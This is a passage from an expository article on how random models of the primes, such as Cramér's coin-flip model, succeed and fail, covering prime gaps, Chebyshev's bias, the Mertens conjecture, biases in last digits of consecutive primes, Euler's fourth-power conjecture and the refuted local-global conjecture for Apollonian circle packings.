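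In longer intervals the coin-flip model also seems to be wrong about typical cases. *Primes in short intervals* (Montgomery and Soundararajan, 2004) concludes that the model is inaccurate on average for intervals up to N whose length h is a fixed power of N. If each prime p is weighted by ln p, the model gives a variance of about h ln N. A form of the prime-tuples conjecture with small enough errors gives about h ln(N/h), which is half as much when h = √N. This smaller variance helps explain why Brent's prime counts in 100 intervals up to a million were so close to the prediction. For those intervals, h ln(N/h) is a third of the coin-flip variance, and including the formula's smaller terms reduces it further.

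### How long can the gaps get?

The same deficit affects the prediction for record gaps. In the Cramér model, the chance that y consecutive numbers near x all fail to be chosen is about e^(−y/ln x). This chance falls to 1/x when y reaches ln²x, so the longest gap is about ln²x.

In 1995 Granville published a corrected model. It first removes every number with a prime factor below a cutoff slightly smaller than ln x. It then flips a coin for each remaining candidate, with a higher probability of heads so that the overall density is still 1/ln x. In a typical interval this makes little difference to the chance of a long gap. But just after a multiple of the product of the removed primes, an interval of length about ln²x has only 89% of the usual number of candidates. The probability that all of them fail is about e^(−0.89y/ln x), which falls to 1/x only when y reaches

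2e^(−γ) ln²x ≈ 1.1229 ln²x

These special starting points are rare, but their number is still x raised to a power that approaches 1 as x grows. The longest gap in Granville's model is therefore at least about 12% longer than in Cramér's.

Banks and colleagues built a model that makes one random choice for each prime instead of one for each number. For every prime p up to a cutoff, it picks one of the p possible remainders at random and deletes all the numbers that leave that remainder when divided by p. The cutoff for a number n is about n^0.5615, which gives the survivors a density of 1/ln n. The real primes come from a similar procedure in which the deleted remainder is always 0 and the cutoff is √n. Each choice of remainder affects numbers all along the number line, so the survivors are not independent of each other. They satisfy the prime-tuples formula with an error of roughly √x for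 fixed patterns, whereas Granville's model has a much larger error.

Suppose that, for each prime up to about √y, we choose a remainder and delete every number in an interval of length y that leaves that remainder when divided by the prime. The longest gap in this model depends on the fewest numbers that can survive, which is a fixed quantity, not a random one. Always choosing remainder 0 leaves about y/ln y numbers. If no other choice leaves substantially fewer, the longest gap is about 1.1229 ln²x. A choice that did would make the gap longer, so 1.1229 is a minimum for the constant in this model.

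In 2019 the proven bounds allowed the longest gap to exceed ln²x by a slowly growing factor. Banks and colleagues asked for a reason, even a heuristic one, to believe that remainder 0 is nearly optimal. They also proved that exceptional zeros would make the ratio of the longest gap to ln²x unbounded in their model. Alpöge's result for Dirichlet L-functions rules out that possibility but does not by itself solve the puzzle.

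### Why the record gaps cannot settle the constant

Granville and Lumley (2020), in *Primes in short intervals*, list the gaps that set new records relative to ln²p, where p is the prime before the gap. These are some of them:

| Prime before the gap | Length of gap | Length divided by ln²p |
|---|---|---|
| 113 | 14 | 0.626 |
| 31,397 | 72 | 0.672 |
| 20,831,323 | 210 | 0.740 |
| 25,056,082,087 | 456 | 0.795 |
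| 218,209,405,436,543 | 906 | 0.831 |
| 1,693,182,318,746,371 | 1,132 | 0.921 |

The ratios rise towards 1, which fits Cramér's prediction, but they could continue past 1. The last ratio is unusually high. The longest gap up to e⁴⁰, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁷, has length 1,248, and its ratio is only 0.78. At that size Cramér's formula predicts 1,600 and Granville's predicts 1,797, so both are much too high.

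Granville and Lumley tried to find out how much of the shortfall comes from using formulas that are accurate only for enormous x. They counted exactly how many candidates remain in intervals after removing multiples of the primes up to 20, which lowered the prediction for e⁴⁰ from 1,797 to 1,420. Their counts also show why data of this size are a weak test of Granville's correction. In an interval of length 1,420, the average number of candidates is 243 and the minimum is 234, a deficit of only 4%. The argument for 1.1229 relies on a deficit of 11%, which appears only for much larger numbers.

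Granville and Lumley also fitted the records with curves of the form ln x (a ln x + b ln ln x + c). The fit was close both with a = 1 and with a = 1.1229. One of their curves has a = 1.1229, b = −5 and c = 6. At ln x = 40, its last two terms reduce the sum in brackets by 12.4, while changing a from 1.1229 to 1 would reduce it by only 4.9. Without a theory of the smaller terms, we cannot tell which leading constant is right. They found no convincing argument for a correction as large as the data suggest.

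### Two conjectures that cannot both be true

Small primes acting together also caused trouble for Hardy and Littlewood. Besides the prime-tuples conjecture, they conjectured that no interval of y consecutive numbers further along contains more primes than the first y numbers. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x, this means

π(x + y) ≤ π(x) + π(y)

for all x and y from 2 on. It seems reasonable because primes become rarer as numbers grow. But in 1973 Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards showed that it contradicts the prime-tuples conjecture.

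A pattern of offsets is permitted if, for every prime p, the offsets miss at least one remainder on division by p. The prime-tuples conjecture implies that each permitted pattern occurs infinitely often among the primes. Hensley and Richards proved that, for every large enough y, some permitted pattern of length y has more members than there are primes up to y. Granville and Lumley give the example y = 3,432. There are 480 primes up to 3,432, but some permitted pattern of that length has at least 481 members. If the prime-tuples conjecture is true, infinitely many intervals of length 3,432 contain more primes than the first 3,432 numbers do.

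Primes are denser on average near the start of the number line, but in an interval starting at 0, every prime removes its multiples counting from 0. Intervals that start elsewhere can have other combinations of remainders when their first number is divided by the small primes. Some of these combinations leave more numbers unremoved, and every combination occurs somewhere on the number line. The Cramér model can't help find the maximum number of primes in an interval of a given length, because it infinitely often produces arbitrarily long runs of consecutive numbers that all count as prime.

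Granville and Lumley keep the prime-tuples conjecture and give up the one that conflicts with it. They conjecture that the fullest permitted patterns of length y start to appear among primes near x when ln x is about y. For y = 3,432, that means numbers with roughly 1,500 digits, so we are unlikely to settle the matter by finding an example.

### Can better coins repair the model?

Excluding multiples of small primes makes the model agree with Maier's theorem. Pintz showed that the coins still vary too much after this change, so their average squared error up to X is too large by a factor of about ln X. Cramér had proved the smaller bound for the primes in 1920, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, about fifteen years before he proposed the model, which contradicts that bound.

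Pintz then asked whether any model with independent coins could avoid this. Suppose we choose a set of candidates that includes all the primes and flip a coin for each. We set the probability of heads, q, so that the expected number of heads matches the number of primes. The variance of the total is then about the number of primes times (1 − q). To bring it down to the right size, 1 − q must be at most a constant divided by ln x. The coins must therefore land heads almost every time, which means nearly all the candidates must be primes. So any model that does more than list the primes must have dependent variables.

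Independent coins can still be useful for other questions. After removing the multiples of small primes, Granville and Lumley use them to predict the largest and smallest numbers of primes in short intervals. For intervals of length (ln x)^A with A above 2, they expect the ratio of actual to expected primes to stay between two constants, one below 1 and one above. Maier's method limits how close to 1 these constants can be, and Granville and Lumley are unsure whether more extreme intervals exist. For lengths around ln²x, their predicted maximum is about 35% higher than the counts for x up to 10¹². They suspect that these values of x are too small for a fair test.

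The question matters in practice. *Faster enumeration of primes* (Harvey, 2026) presents algorithms for listing all the primes up to N. The fastest one works on short intervals and needs an upper limit on the number of "square-primes" in each. A square-prime is a prime times a perfect square, such as 12 = 3 × 4. Harvey assumes that the interval from x to x + ln³x always contains fewer than 3 ln²x square-primes, where the average is about 1.64 ln²x. A result about almost all intervals would not be enough, because a single interval over the limit would make the list wrong.

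Harvey cites Maier's theorem as a reason to distrust the plain coin-flip argument for this assumption. He relies instead on reasoning like Granville and Lumley's, under which deviations may be permanent but seem to be bounded. He also checked every interval of this kind up to 2⁵² (about 4.5 × 10¹⁵), and the counts stayed far below his limit. Between 2³⁰ and 2³¹ the fullest interval had 12.1% too many square-primes, and between 2⁵¹ and 2⁵² it had 12.4% too many. With independent coins, the largest excess should have shrunk by about a quarter over that range, so this is modest evidence for lasting deviations.

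In case the assumption is false, the algorithm also counts the odd square-primes up to N by a separate method and compares this count with the number in the list. If an overfull interval has left the list short, the algorithm returns "FAIL" instead of a wrong answer. Harvey also gives two slower algorithms that do not need the assumption. They rely instead on a proof that overfull intervals are very rare.

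## Which patterns in the primes did the coin-flip model miss, and why were they hard to see?

The coin-flip model gets a main prediction wrong in Maier's intervals. In other cases, its main prediction holds but it misses a smaller effect. The oldest example of such an effect is in a race between two kinds of primes.

Every prime above 2 has the form 4n + 1 (5, 13, 17, …) or 4n + 3 (3, 7, 11, …). If each new prime were equally likely to be either kind, the ratio of the two counts would approach 1, and mathematicians have proved that it does. But in a letter of 1853, the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev remarked that there are notably more primes of the form 4n + 3. Granville and Martin's *Prime Number Races* reports that the 4n + 1 primes first take the lead at 26,861. They lose it at the next prime, 26,863, which has the form 4n + 3, and do not lead again until 616,841.

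A single lopsided race is weak evidence of a bias. Up to any point below 100 billion, the 4n + 1 primes have led at no more than about 2.8% of the numbers. With fair coins, a given side would lead that little in about one race in nine. The better evidence is that other races also tilt against the side containing the squares of primes. Primes of the form 3n + 2 usually lead those of the form 3n + 1, primes ending in 3 or 7 usually lead those ending in 1 or 9, and 8n + 1 usually trails 8n + 3, 8n + 5 and 8n + 7.

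### Why squares of primes matter

The race modulo 4 has a Dirichlet L-function, 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …. Its logarithm is a sum over primes and their powers, in which a prime has weight 1, its square 1/2 and its cube 1/3. The zeros of the function therefore govern a combined count of primes and prime powers. This combined count, rather than the count of primes alone, favours neither side.

The square of any odd prime has the form 4n + 1, as 9, 25 and 49 do. These squares add to the 4n + 1 total, so it needs fewer primes to match the 4n + 3 total. Up to x, primes of the form 4n + 3 should therefore outnumber those of the form 4n + 1 by about half the number of odd primes up to √x, or roughly √x/ln x.

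| Up to | 4n + 3 | 4n + 1 | Actual lead | Lead expected from squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87 | 80 | 7 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 619 | 609 | 10 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 4,808 | 4,783 | 25 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 39,322 | 39,175 | 147 | 83.5 |

The actual lead wanders around the expected one. If all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2, we can write them as 1/2 + iγ, and for large x

lead / (√x/ln x) ≈ 1 + 2 × (the sum of sin(γ ln x)/γ over all γ > 0)

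The 1 comes from the squares of primes. Each zero adds a wave that rises and falls as ln x grows, and the 4n + 1 primes lead when the waves add up to less than −1. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the 4n + 1 and 4n + 3 primes each take the lead infinitely often.

If the primes behaved like independent coin flips, random variation would hide this bias. The gap between the two sides would typically be about √(x/ln x), which is √ln x times the lead from squares. As x grew, the squares would matter less, and each side would lead about half the time. We can see the bias only because the primes stay much closer to an even split than coin flips do. Brent found that the count of all primes also varies less than the coin-flip model predicts.

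### How often does 4n + 3 lead?

In 1962 Stanisław Knapowski and Pál Turán conjectured that the share of numbers x at which 4n + 3 leads approaches 100%. *Sums of two squares are strongly biased towards quadratic residues* (2021) recounts how Jerzy Kaczorowski refuted this by showing that the share never converges. His proof assumes the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions. The waves depend on ln x, so a spell in which 4n + 1 leads lasts for a fixed proportion of x, however large x is, and such spells keep lowering the share. One ran from 18.5 to 19.0 billion, about 3% of all the numbers up to that point.

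In *Chebyshev's Bias*, Rubinstein and Sarnak (1994) used a different average, the logarithmic density. It weights each x by 1/x, so the stretch from 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ counts as much as the stretch from 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹. By this measure, 4n + 3 leads 99.59% of the time.

Rubinstein and Sarnak needed two assumptions to get the 99.59% figure. Under the generalized Riemann hypothesis, every wave has a fixed height relative to √x. The Grand Simplicity Hypothesis states that no combination of the numbers γ with whole-number coefficients adds up to zero unless every coefficient is zero. The positions of the waves then behave like independent random angles, which let them calculate how often the sum of the waves falls below −1. So the figure also depends on assumed independence, but among the zeros instead of the primes. Their main reason for believing the second assumption is that nobody knows of any reason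 for different zeros to be related.

The November 2026 proof settles the first assumption, and Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it passed his own checks. The proof does not cover the Grand Simplicity Hypothesis, which still seems to be unproved. Even one of its consequences, that no zero is repeated, is only partly proved. Lamzouri (2026) shows in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros…* that more than 67.25% of the zeta function's zeros are unrepeated.

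Rubinstein and Sarnak needed only the generalized Riemann hypothesis to show that the lead, divided by √x/ln x, has a definite long-run distribution, and that 4n + 1 leads for a positive share of the time. They needed the second assumption to show that this share has an exact value and to calculate it. Some of the theory no longer needs any assumption.

Hayani (2025), in *Chebyshev's bias without linear independence*, avoided the second assumption by counting each prime p as 1/√p. In this weighted race, the share of numbers at which 4n + 3 leads does approach 100%, in the ordinary sense of "share". The squares of primes again explain the lead. Each square p² contributes half of 1/√(p²), or 1/(2p), and the sum of these terms grows without limit, like half of ln ln x. The waves die away for almost all x, so they rarely overcome this sum. The result is still conditional, because Hayani assumed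 the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

### The crossing at 10³¹⁶

The same squares affect the count of all primes. The Cramér model predicts about Li(x) primes up to x, where Li(x) is the integral of 1/ln t from 2 to x. This prediction is always too high in the tables. Granville and Martin list an excess of 753 at x = 10⁸, 38,262 at 10¹² and 1,932,355,207 at 10²².

Here too, Li(x) estimates the number of primes up to x, plus half the number of squares of primes, a third of the number of cubes, and so on. Subtracting half of Li(√x) removes most of the excess of Li(x) over the actual count of primes. At 10²² the corrected prediction is too low by 126,677,992, and at other powers of ten it is sometimes too high.

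The difference between Li(x) and the true count π(x), divided by √x/ln x, has the same formula as before, with waves that come from the zeros of the zeta function. Littlewood proved that π(x) also overtakes Li(x) infinitely often, but he did not find an example, and nobody has reached one by counting. plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* cites a calculation by Jan Büthe that rules out any crossing up to 10¹⁹, and a proof by Kuok Fai Chao and Roger Plymen that one occurs near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. Carter Bays and Richard Hudson had located that crossing in 1999 by adding the waves from many zeros, and argued that it is probably the first.

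Squares contribute 1 in all three races below, but the size of the waves differs between races. *Highly biased prime number races* (2012) notes that zeros with small γ reduce a bias the most because their waves are the largest.

| Usual leader and rival | Smallest γ | Standard deviation of the waves | How often the rival leads | Rival's first lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4n + 3 and 4n + 1 | 6.02 | 0.39 | 0.41% | 26,861 |
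| 3n + 2 and 3n + 1 | 8.04 | 0.34 | 0.10% | 608,981,813,029 |
| Li(x) and π(x) | 14.13 | 0.21 | 0.000026% | probably near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶ |

For π(x) to overtake Li(x), the waves must reach almost five standard deviations below zero. Littlewood's proof gives little idea of when that happens, because the leads it guarantees grow only like ln ln ln x relative to √x/ln x. The factor ln ln ln x is 1.33 at x = 10¹⁹ and 1.89 at x = 10³¹⁶.

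### A conjecture that every calculation supported

The computed values of M(x), the running sum of the Möbius values +1, −1 and 0, were similarly misleading. In 1897 Franz Mertens tabulated M(x) up to x = 10,000 and wrongly conjectured that |M(x)| < √x for every x above 1, which would have implied the Riemann hypothesis. By 1985 calculations had reached x = 7.8 billion, and |M(x)| had never exceeded 0.571√x beyond x = 200.

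Independent coin flips would eventually break this limit. Their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.78√x, so at any given large x its absolute value exceeds √x about 20% of the time. If we check the sum at 10², 10⁴, 10⁶ and so on, the checks are nearly independent, because each new stretch is about a hundred times as long as everything before it. The chance that the sum stays within √x at all of the first k checks is therefore about 0.8^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows. The sum also eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √x.

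Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the Mertens conjecture in 1985. M(x)/√x is also a sum of waves, with the same values of γ as for π(x) but different heights. A. E. Ingham had shown in 1942 that if the values of γ satisfy no whole-number relations, enough waves eventually line up to push the ratio past any limit. Without relying on that assumption, Odlyzko and te Riele used the first 2,000 zeros, calculated to about 100 digits, to search for a value of ln x at which many of the waves nearly line up.

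The last step uses a weighted average of M(x)/√x over a range of x, chosen so that only finitely many zeros affect it. Since an average cannot exceed the largest value in it, a high enough average proves that M(x)/√x is high somewhere, without identifying where. Odlyzko and te Riele showed that the ratio goes above 1.06 and below −1.009, each infinitely often. Nobody has found an explicit x that breaks the conjecture, and the known upper bounds on the smallest such x have too many digits to write out.

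For both M(x) and Li(x), the coin-flip model gave correct reason to doubt a conclusion that the data seemed to support, but it described the data poorly. With coins, the chance that π(x) stays below Li(x) up to 10¹⁹ is around one in a billion, so the tables were good evidence against independent coins but much weaker evidence that π(x) would never overtake Li(x). Someone who rejected the coins could still have treated the waves as independent, which allows long quiet stretches but predicts that they end.

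Although the coin-flip model correctly predicts that the counts of primes of the form 4n + 1 and 4n + 3 keep overtaking each other, it is wrong that each count leads half the time.

### The last digits of consecutive primes

The last digits of consecutive primes don't follow the simplest random prediction. Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and each ending accounts for a quarter of the primes in the long run. If the last digit of one prime were independent of the last digit of the next, each of the 16 possible pairs of endings would make up a sixteenth of the total, or 6.25 million pairs for the first 100 million primes. *Unexpected biases in the distribution of consecutive primes* (Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan, 2016) gives the actual counts, shown here in millions.

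| Prime ends in | Next ends in 1 | Next ends in 3 | Next ends in 7 | Next ends in 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 7.43 | 7.50 | 5.44 |
| 3 | 6.01 | 4.44 | 7.04 | 7.50 |
| 7 | 6.37 | 6.76 | 4.44 | 7.43 |
| 9 | 7.99 | 6.37 | 6.01 | 4.62 |

Pairs of consecutive primes with the same last digit are 26% to 29% less common than they would be if all pairs of last digits were equally common. This shortfall is far larger than Chebyshev's bias. Among primes up to a million, the counts for the most and least common of the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9 differ by less than 0.4%.

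Part of the deficit arises because, after a prime ending in 1, numbers ending in 3, 7 and 9 all come before the next number ending in 1, and any of them may be prime. We can estimate this effect with a coin-flip model that skips multiples of 2 and 5. Near two billion, where this set of primes ends, each remaining number is prime with a probability of about 12%. For primes ending in 1, the model then predicts that the next prime ends in 3 in about 7.5 million pairs, in 7 in 6.6 million, in 9 in 5.8 million and in 1 in 5.1 million. This accounts for roughly two thirds of the deficit in repeated endings. But Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan point out that for very large x this effect is too small to explain the bias they predict, because gaps shorter than 10 become too rare.

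The coin-flip model also ranks the endings in the wrong order. After a prime ending in 1, the next candidate ends in 3, so the model predicts that the next prime will end in 3 more often than in 7. In fact 7 is more common, because of the prime-tuple correction for the prime 3: two numbers are twice as likely to both be prime if their difference is a multiple of 3. The possible gaps from an ending of 1 to an ending of 7 are 6, 16, 26 and so on, and the smallest is a multiple of 3. The same gaps lead from 3 to 9 and from 7 to 3. All three pairs exceed the model's estimate by 0.9 to 1.0 million.

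Two primes with the same last digit differ by 10, 20, 30 or another multiple of 10. Gaps that are multiples of 3 are favoured, and the first of these is 30, the third on the list. Multiples of 7 are also favoured, and the first is 70, the seventh on the list. For every prime p other than 2 and 5, the first favoured gap is likewise the p-th on the list, the latest place it could be. For pairs with different last digits, it comes earlier on average. Gaps between consecutive primes near two billion average about 21, so consecutive primes with the same last digit are often too close together to have a favoured gap.

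Adding up these losses over small primes and their products gives a total that grows like ln ln x. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan also corrected for the requirement that no prime lies in between. They conjecture that the count for a repeated ending is an equal share multiplied by

1 − (3/2) × (ln ln x)/(ln x)

with smaller corrections of order 1/ln x. For a pair of different endings, the main correction is +(1/2) × (ln ln x)/(ln x).

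The derivation is not a proof, even if we grant the prime-tuples conjecture in its usual form, because it applies the conjecture to sets of numbers that grow with x. It also keeps only the corrections for pairs, on the assumption that those for three or more numbers nearly cancel. Its predictions fit the data well. Up to 10¹², there are about 8.60 billion pairs of consecutive primes in which both leave remainder 1 when divided by 3. The detailed version of the prediction gives 8.63 billion, while an equal share would be 9.40 billion.

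The bias fades because ln x grows faster than ln ln x, but very slowly. Up to 10⁹, consecutive primes that both end in 1 occur 27% less often than an equal share would predict. Up to 10¹² the deficit is 21%, and the formula with the 1/ln x correction still gives about 4% at 10¹⁰⁰. An equal share may therefore be the correct limit and still be a poor estimate for any list of primes a computer can produce.

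Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan conjecture that, for division by 3 or 4, a prime with remainder 1 is followed more often by a prime with the other remainder than by another with remainder 1, and likewise in reverse. They expect this to hold among the primes up to every x from 5 on, whereas Li(x)'s lead over π(x) eventually ends. The predicted difference grows almost as fast as the number of primes, so waves of size about √x are too small to reverse it.

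The effect was visible in small tables, but few people had looked for it. Knapowski and Turán guessed in a 1977 paper that the four pairs of remainders on division by 4 are not equally probable. Chung-Ming Ko published counts for several divisors in 2002. In 2011 Avner Ash and three colleagues began to explain the bias using prime-tuple corrections, but they could not tell from their formula whether it would disappear in the limit.

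The improved theory predicts that a prime ending in 1 is followed more often by one ending in 3 than by one ending in 7. But in counts of the primes up to x, the order is reversed for every x from 41,231 to about 507.6 billion. Near 508.2 billion, the count for 3 moves ahead, apparently for good. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan suspect that smaller terms, which they did not calculate, had the opposite effect before then.

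## What happens when an equation has structure that the estimate ignores?

The estimate for pairs of neighbouring primes failed because every second number is even, which is easy to see. Estimates for equations can fail just as completely, but the algebraic rules that cause this are often much harder to find.

Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994. In 1971, Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam had studied what would happen if the nth powers were a random set of about the same density. Christiano and colleagues work through this kind of estimate for each n.

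They fix a and let b be at most a, so that aⁿ + bⁿ is more than aⁿ and at most 2aⁿ. That range contains aⁿ whole numbers. Exactly a of them have the form aⁿ + bⁿ, one for each b, and about (2^(1/n) − 1)a of them are nth powers. If these two properties are independent, the expected number with both is

a × (2^(1/n) − 1)a / aⁿ = (2^(1/n) − 1) / a^(n−2)

For n = 2, the expected number of solutions is 0.41 for every a, so solutions should be plentiful. For n = 3 it is 0.26/a, and the sum over all a grows without limit, but only logarithmically. For n = 4 it is 0.19/a², which has a finite sum. To get probabilities, Christiano and colleagues round the number of nth powers down to a whole number for each a and treat different values of a as independent.

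| n | Estimated probability of a solution | Solutions that exist |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | infinitely many |
| 3 | 100% | none |
| 4 | 2.8% | none |
| 5 | 0.14% | none |

All the exponents from 6 up add only 0.005%.

The corrections for n = 4 are small. When a is 6, the only fourth power in the range is 7⁴, and 7⁴ − 6⁴ = 1,105 is not a fourth power, so the estimate falls from 2.8% to 2.3%. If a, b and c have a common factor, dividing by it gives a smaller solution, so we need to count only solutions without one, which lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Fourth powers and numbers of the form a⁴ + b⁴ are both more common near the bottom of the range, which raises the estimate to 1.7%. Fourth powers also leave a remainder of only 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which raises it to 2.2%. Other primes shift the estimate in no consistent direction. Checking a modest number of further small cases reduces the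 probability of a solution to about 0.01%.

### One solution would produce infinitely many

For n = 3, the estimate predicts about one solution with a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million, but there are none. Christiano and colleagues put the probability of such a long run without a solution at about 5%, so a search alone gives only moderate reason to doubt the estimate.

Algebra gives a much better reason. Suppose that a³ + b³ = c³, with a larger than b. (They can't be equal, because 2a³ is never a cube.) Then

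[b(2a³ + b³)]³ + [c(a³ − b³)]³ = [a(a³ + 2b³)]³

We can check this by expanding both sides and replacing c³ with a³ + b³. The formula gives a new solution in larger numbers that isn't a multiple of the old one, and applying it repeatedly gives infinitely many.

The equation a³ + b³ = c³ has no solutions to start from, so we can try the formula on a related one, a³ + b³ = 9c³. This has the solution a = 2, b = 1, c = 1. From that solution, the formula gives another, 20³ + (−17)³ = 9 × 7³.

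Solutions for different values of a are not independent, because one solution implies infinitely many others. The expected number of solutions can therefore be infinite even when the probability of having any is well below 1. This dependence alone doesn't rule solutions out, but Christiano and colleagues use a longer formula of the same kind and report that, on more careful analysis, every large solution must come from a smaller one through that formula. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0.

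The repaired argument gives the right answer, but it is hardly a heuristic any more, because showing that every large solution comes from a smaller one is most of a proof for n = 3. Mathematicians found rules linking large solutions to smaller ones centuries before Wiles proved the theorem for all n, so someone making the estimate could have learned of the problem with it without waiting for his proof.

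### Euler was wrong about fourth powers

In 1772 Leonhard Euler proposed that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. But the independence estimate, which ignores any structure in the equation, predicts that solutions exist. There are about N³ choices of a, b and c up to N, and the chance that the sum is a fourth power is about a constant times 1/N³, so each tenfold extension of the search should add the same expected number of solutions. The expected number with d up to N is roughly 0.1 ln N, which grows without limit but very slowly.

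For a long time the data seemed to support Euler. According to MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, searches had ruled out solutions with d up to 10,000 by 1948 and up to 220,000 by 1967. But the estimate predicts only about 1.2 solutions up to 220,000, so finding none had a probability of about 30%. In 1988 Noam Elkies published a solution with d = 20,615,673 and showed that there are infinitely many. Roger Frye then found the smallest one by computer:

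95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴

Euler's broader conjecture was that it takes at least n positive nth powers to add up to another nth power. As *Elliptic curves and integral solutions to A⁴+B⁴+C⁴=D⁴* recounts, Lander and Parkin had already refuted it for fifth powers in 1966, with 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. For n = 3, the broader conjecture is the cubic case of Fermat's last theorem. The expected number of solutions grows logarithmically in all these cases, so counting candidates does not predict that cubes behave differently from fourth and fifth powers.

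Elkies found his solution by looking for points on elliptic curves, a type of curve on which formulas like the one above turn known solutions into new ones. The equation a³ + b³ = c³ also describes an elliptic curve, but on that curve the formulas have nothing to start from, whereas Elkies found a starting point and got infinitely many solutions. So knowing that such formulas exist doesn't tell us whether the estimate is too high or too low. Christiano and colleagues consider the reversal for cubes very unusual and say that the simple estimate is typically right when it predicts a few sparse solutions, though they do not count how often.

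### The squares missing from a circle packing

If three circles all touch one another, exactly two other circles touch all three. Adding those two, and repeating the step for every new trio of touching circles, produces an Apollonian circle packing. The curvature of a circle is 1 divided by its radius, with a minus sign for an outer circle that contains the others. René Descartes found that the curvatures of four circles that all touch one another satisfy

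(a + b + c + d)² = 2(a² + b² + c² + d²)

For given b, c and d, the two possible values of a add up to 2(b + c + d), so if the first four curvatures are whole numbers, all the later ones are too. One packing starts with curvatures −3, 5, 8 and 8. The other circle that touches the circles with curvatures 5, 8 and 8 has curvature 2(5 + 8 + 8) + 3 = 45. Replacing the 5 in the same way gives 21, and replacing an 8 gives 12.

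Every curvature in this packing leaves a remainder of 0, 5, 8, 12, 20 or 21 when divided by 24. Elena Fuchs proved that remainders impose no further restrictions, whatever number we divide by. The local-global conjecture is that only finitely many positive integers with an allowed remainder are missing from the packing's curvatures. Five mathematicians proposed the conjecture in 2003, and Fuchs and Katherine Sanden later revised it.

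A random model supports the conjecture. The number of circles with curvature up to N grows like N^1.3, so an allowed number near N is, on average, the curvature of roughly a constant times N^0.3 circles. If curvatures fell at random on the allowed numbers, the chance of missing a given allowed number near N would shrink like e^(−constant × N^0.3). The sum of these chances over all allowed numbers is finite, so only finitely many of them should be missing.

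In 2012 Jean Bourgain and Alex Kontorovich proved that almost all allowed numbers appear, meaning that the missing share shrinks to zero. In Quanta Magazine's *Two Students Unravel a Widely Believed Math Conjecture* (2023), Kontorovich says mathematicians assumed there were no lasting exceptions mostly because the two or three best-studied packings followed the conjecture so well.

The conjecture is false. In the summer of 2023, Summer Haag, a graduate student, plotted which pairs of curvatures occur together in some packing. She made about 120 plots, each covering 1,000 numbers on each axis, and saw nothing unusual. When she extended them to 10,000, one plot had regular rows and columns of missing pairs that did not fade out. Her colleague James Rickards first suspected a bug in his code, but the pattern was real. No packing contains both a number of the form 24m² and a number of the form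 8n² where n is not a multiple of 3. For example, 8 and 24 never occur together.

*The local-global conjecture for Apollonian circle packings is false* (Haag, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023) explains the pattern with quadratic reciprocity, a theorem Gauss proved. For an odd prime p that does not divide a, let (a/p) be +1 if a leaves the same remainder on division by p as some perfect square, and −1 otherwise. For a composite number b, (a/b) is the product of the values for the prime factors of b, including repeats, with a separate definition for the factor 2. Quadratic reciprocity implies (a/b) = (b/a) whenever a and b are positive, have no common factor and each leave remainder 0 or 1 on division by 4. All the positive curvatures in the packing that starts with −3, 5, 8 and 8 leave one of those remainders.

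The proof that this packing contains no perfect squares has four steps:

1. Take a circle of curvature n and all the circles touching it whose curvatures c have no factor in common with n. The value of (c/n) is the same for all of them. For the circle of curvature 5, these neighbours include 8 and 12. They leave remainders 3 and 2 on division by 5, which no square does, so the value is −1.
2. If two touching circles have curvatures a and b with no common factor, then (a/b) = (b/a), so both circles have the same value.
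3. Any two circles in the packing are the ends of some chain of touching circles in which neighbouring curvatures have no common factor. Every circle therefore has the value −1.
4. If n is a perfect square, each of its prime factors appears an even number of times, so the value for a circle of curvature n would be +1. No such circle can exist.

So 36, 144, 324 and all later squares of multiples of 6 are missing, although their remainders on division by 24 are allowed. A similar argument rules out 24, 96, 216 and every other number of the form 24m². Up to 10 billion, these two families contain about 37,000 of the 2.5 billion allowed numbers. A random sample of allowed numbers would be very unlikely to reveal them, and they are too rare to contradict Bourgain and Kontorovich's theorem.

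Checking remainders cannot find the missing squares, because each one leaves the same remainder as some curvature that does occur. Stange (2024), in *An illustrated introduction to the arithmetic of Apollonian circle packings*, describes the Chinese remainder theorem as a form of independence between divisors with no common factor, and quadratic reciprocity as a deep way that two different primes interact. The conjecture accounted for remainders but not for this interaction.

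Haag and colleagues sort the packings into 14 types and prove that the conjecture fails for 12 of them. In some types, a similar law for fourth powers rules out families of fourth powers instead of squares. The two types with no known obstruction include the strip packing, which starts with 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the bug-eye packing, which starts with −1, 2, 2 and 3. These are among the simplest packings to compute, so the ones people were most likely to try first were unrepresentative.

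Under the repaired conjecture, only finitely many allowed numbers are missing outside the families that reciprocity forbids. Haag and colleagues tested it on three packings of each type, up to limits between 10 billion and a trillion. The packing that starts with −3, 5, 8 and 8 gives strong support, since only 676 numbers outside those families are missing up to 10 billion and the largest is 3,122,880. The evidence is weaker for the packing that starts with −20, 36, 49 and 49, where about two million allowed numbers are missing up to a trillion and the largest is about 56 billion.

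The repair may leave out smaller effects. The largest missing numbers are multiples of 5 more often than expected, and Haag and colleagues suspect that some families of curvatures are unusually rare but not forbidden. *The Local-Global Conjecture is False for Generalized Circle Packings* (2025) extends the refutation to other kinds of packing. But Kontorovich proved a version of the original conjecture for packings of spheres.

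### Polynomials with a predictable number of factors

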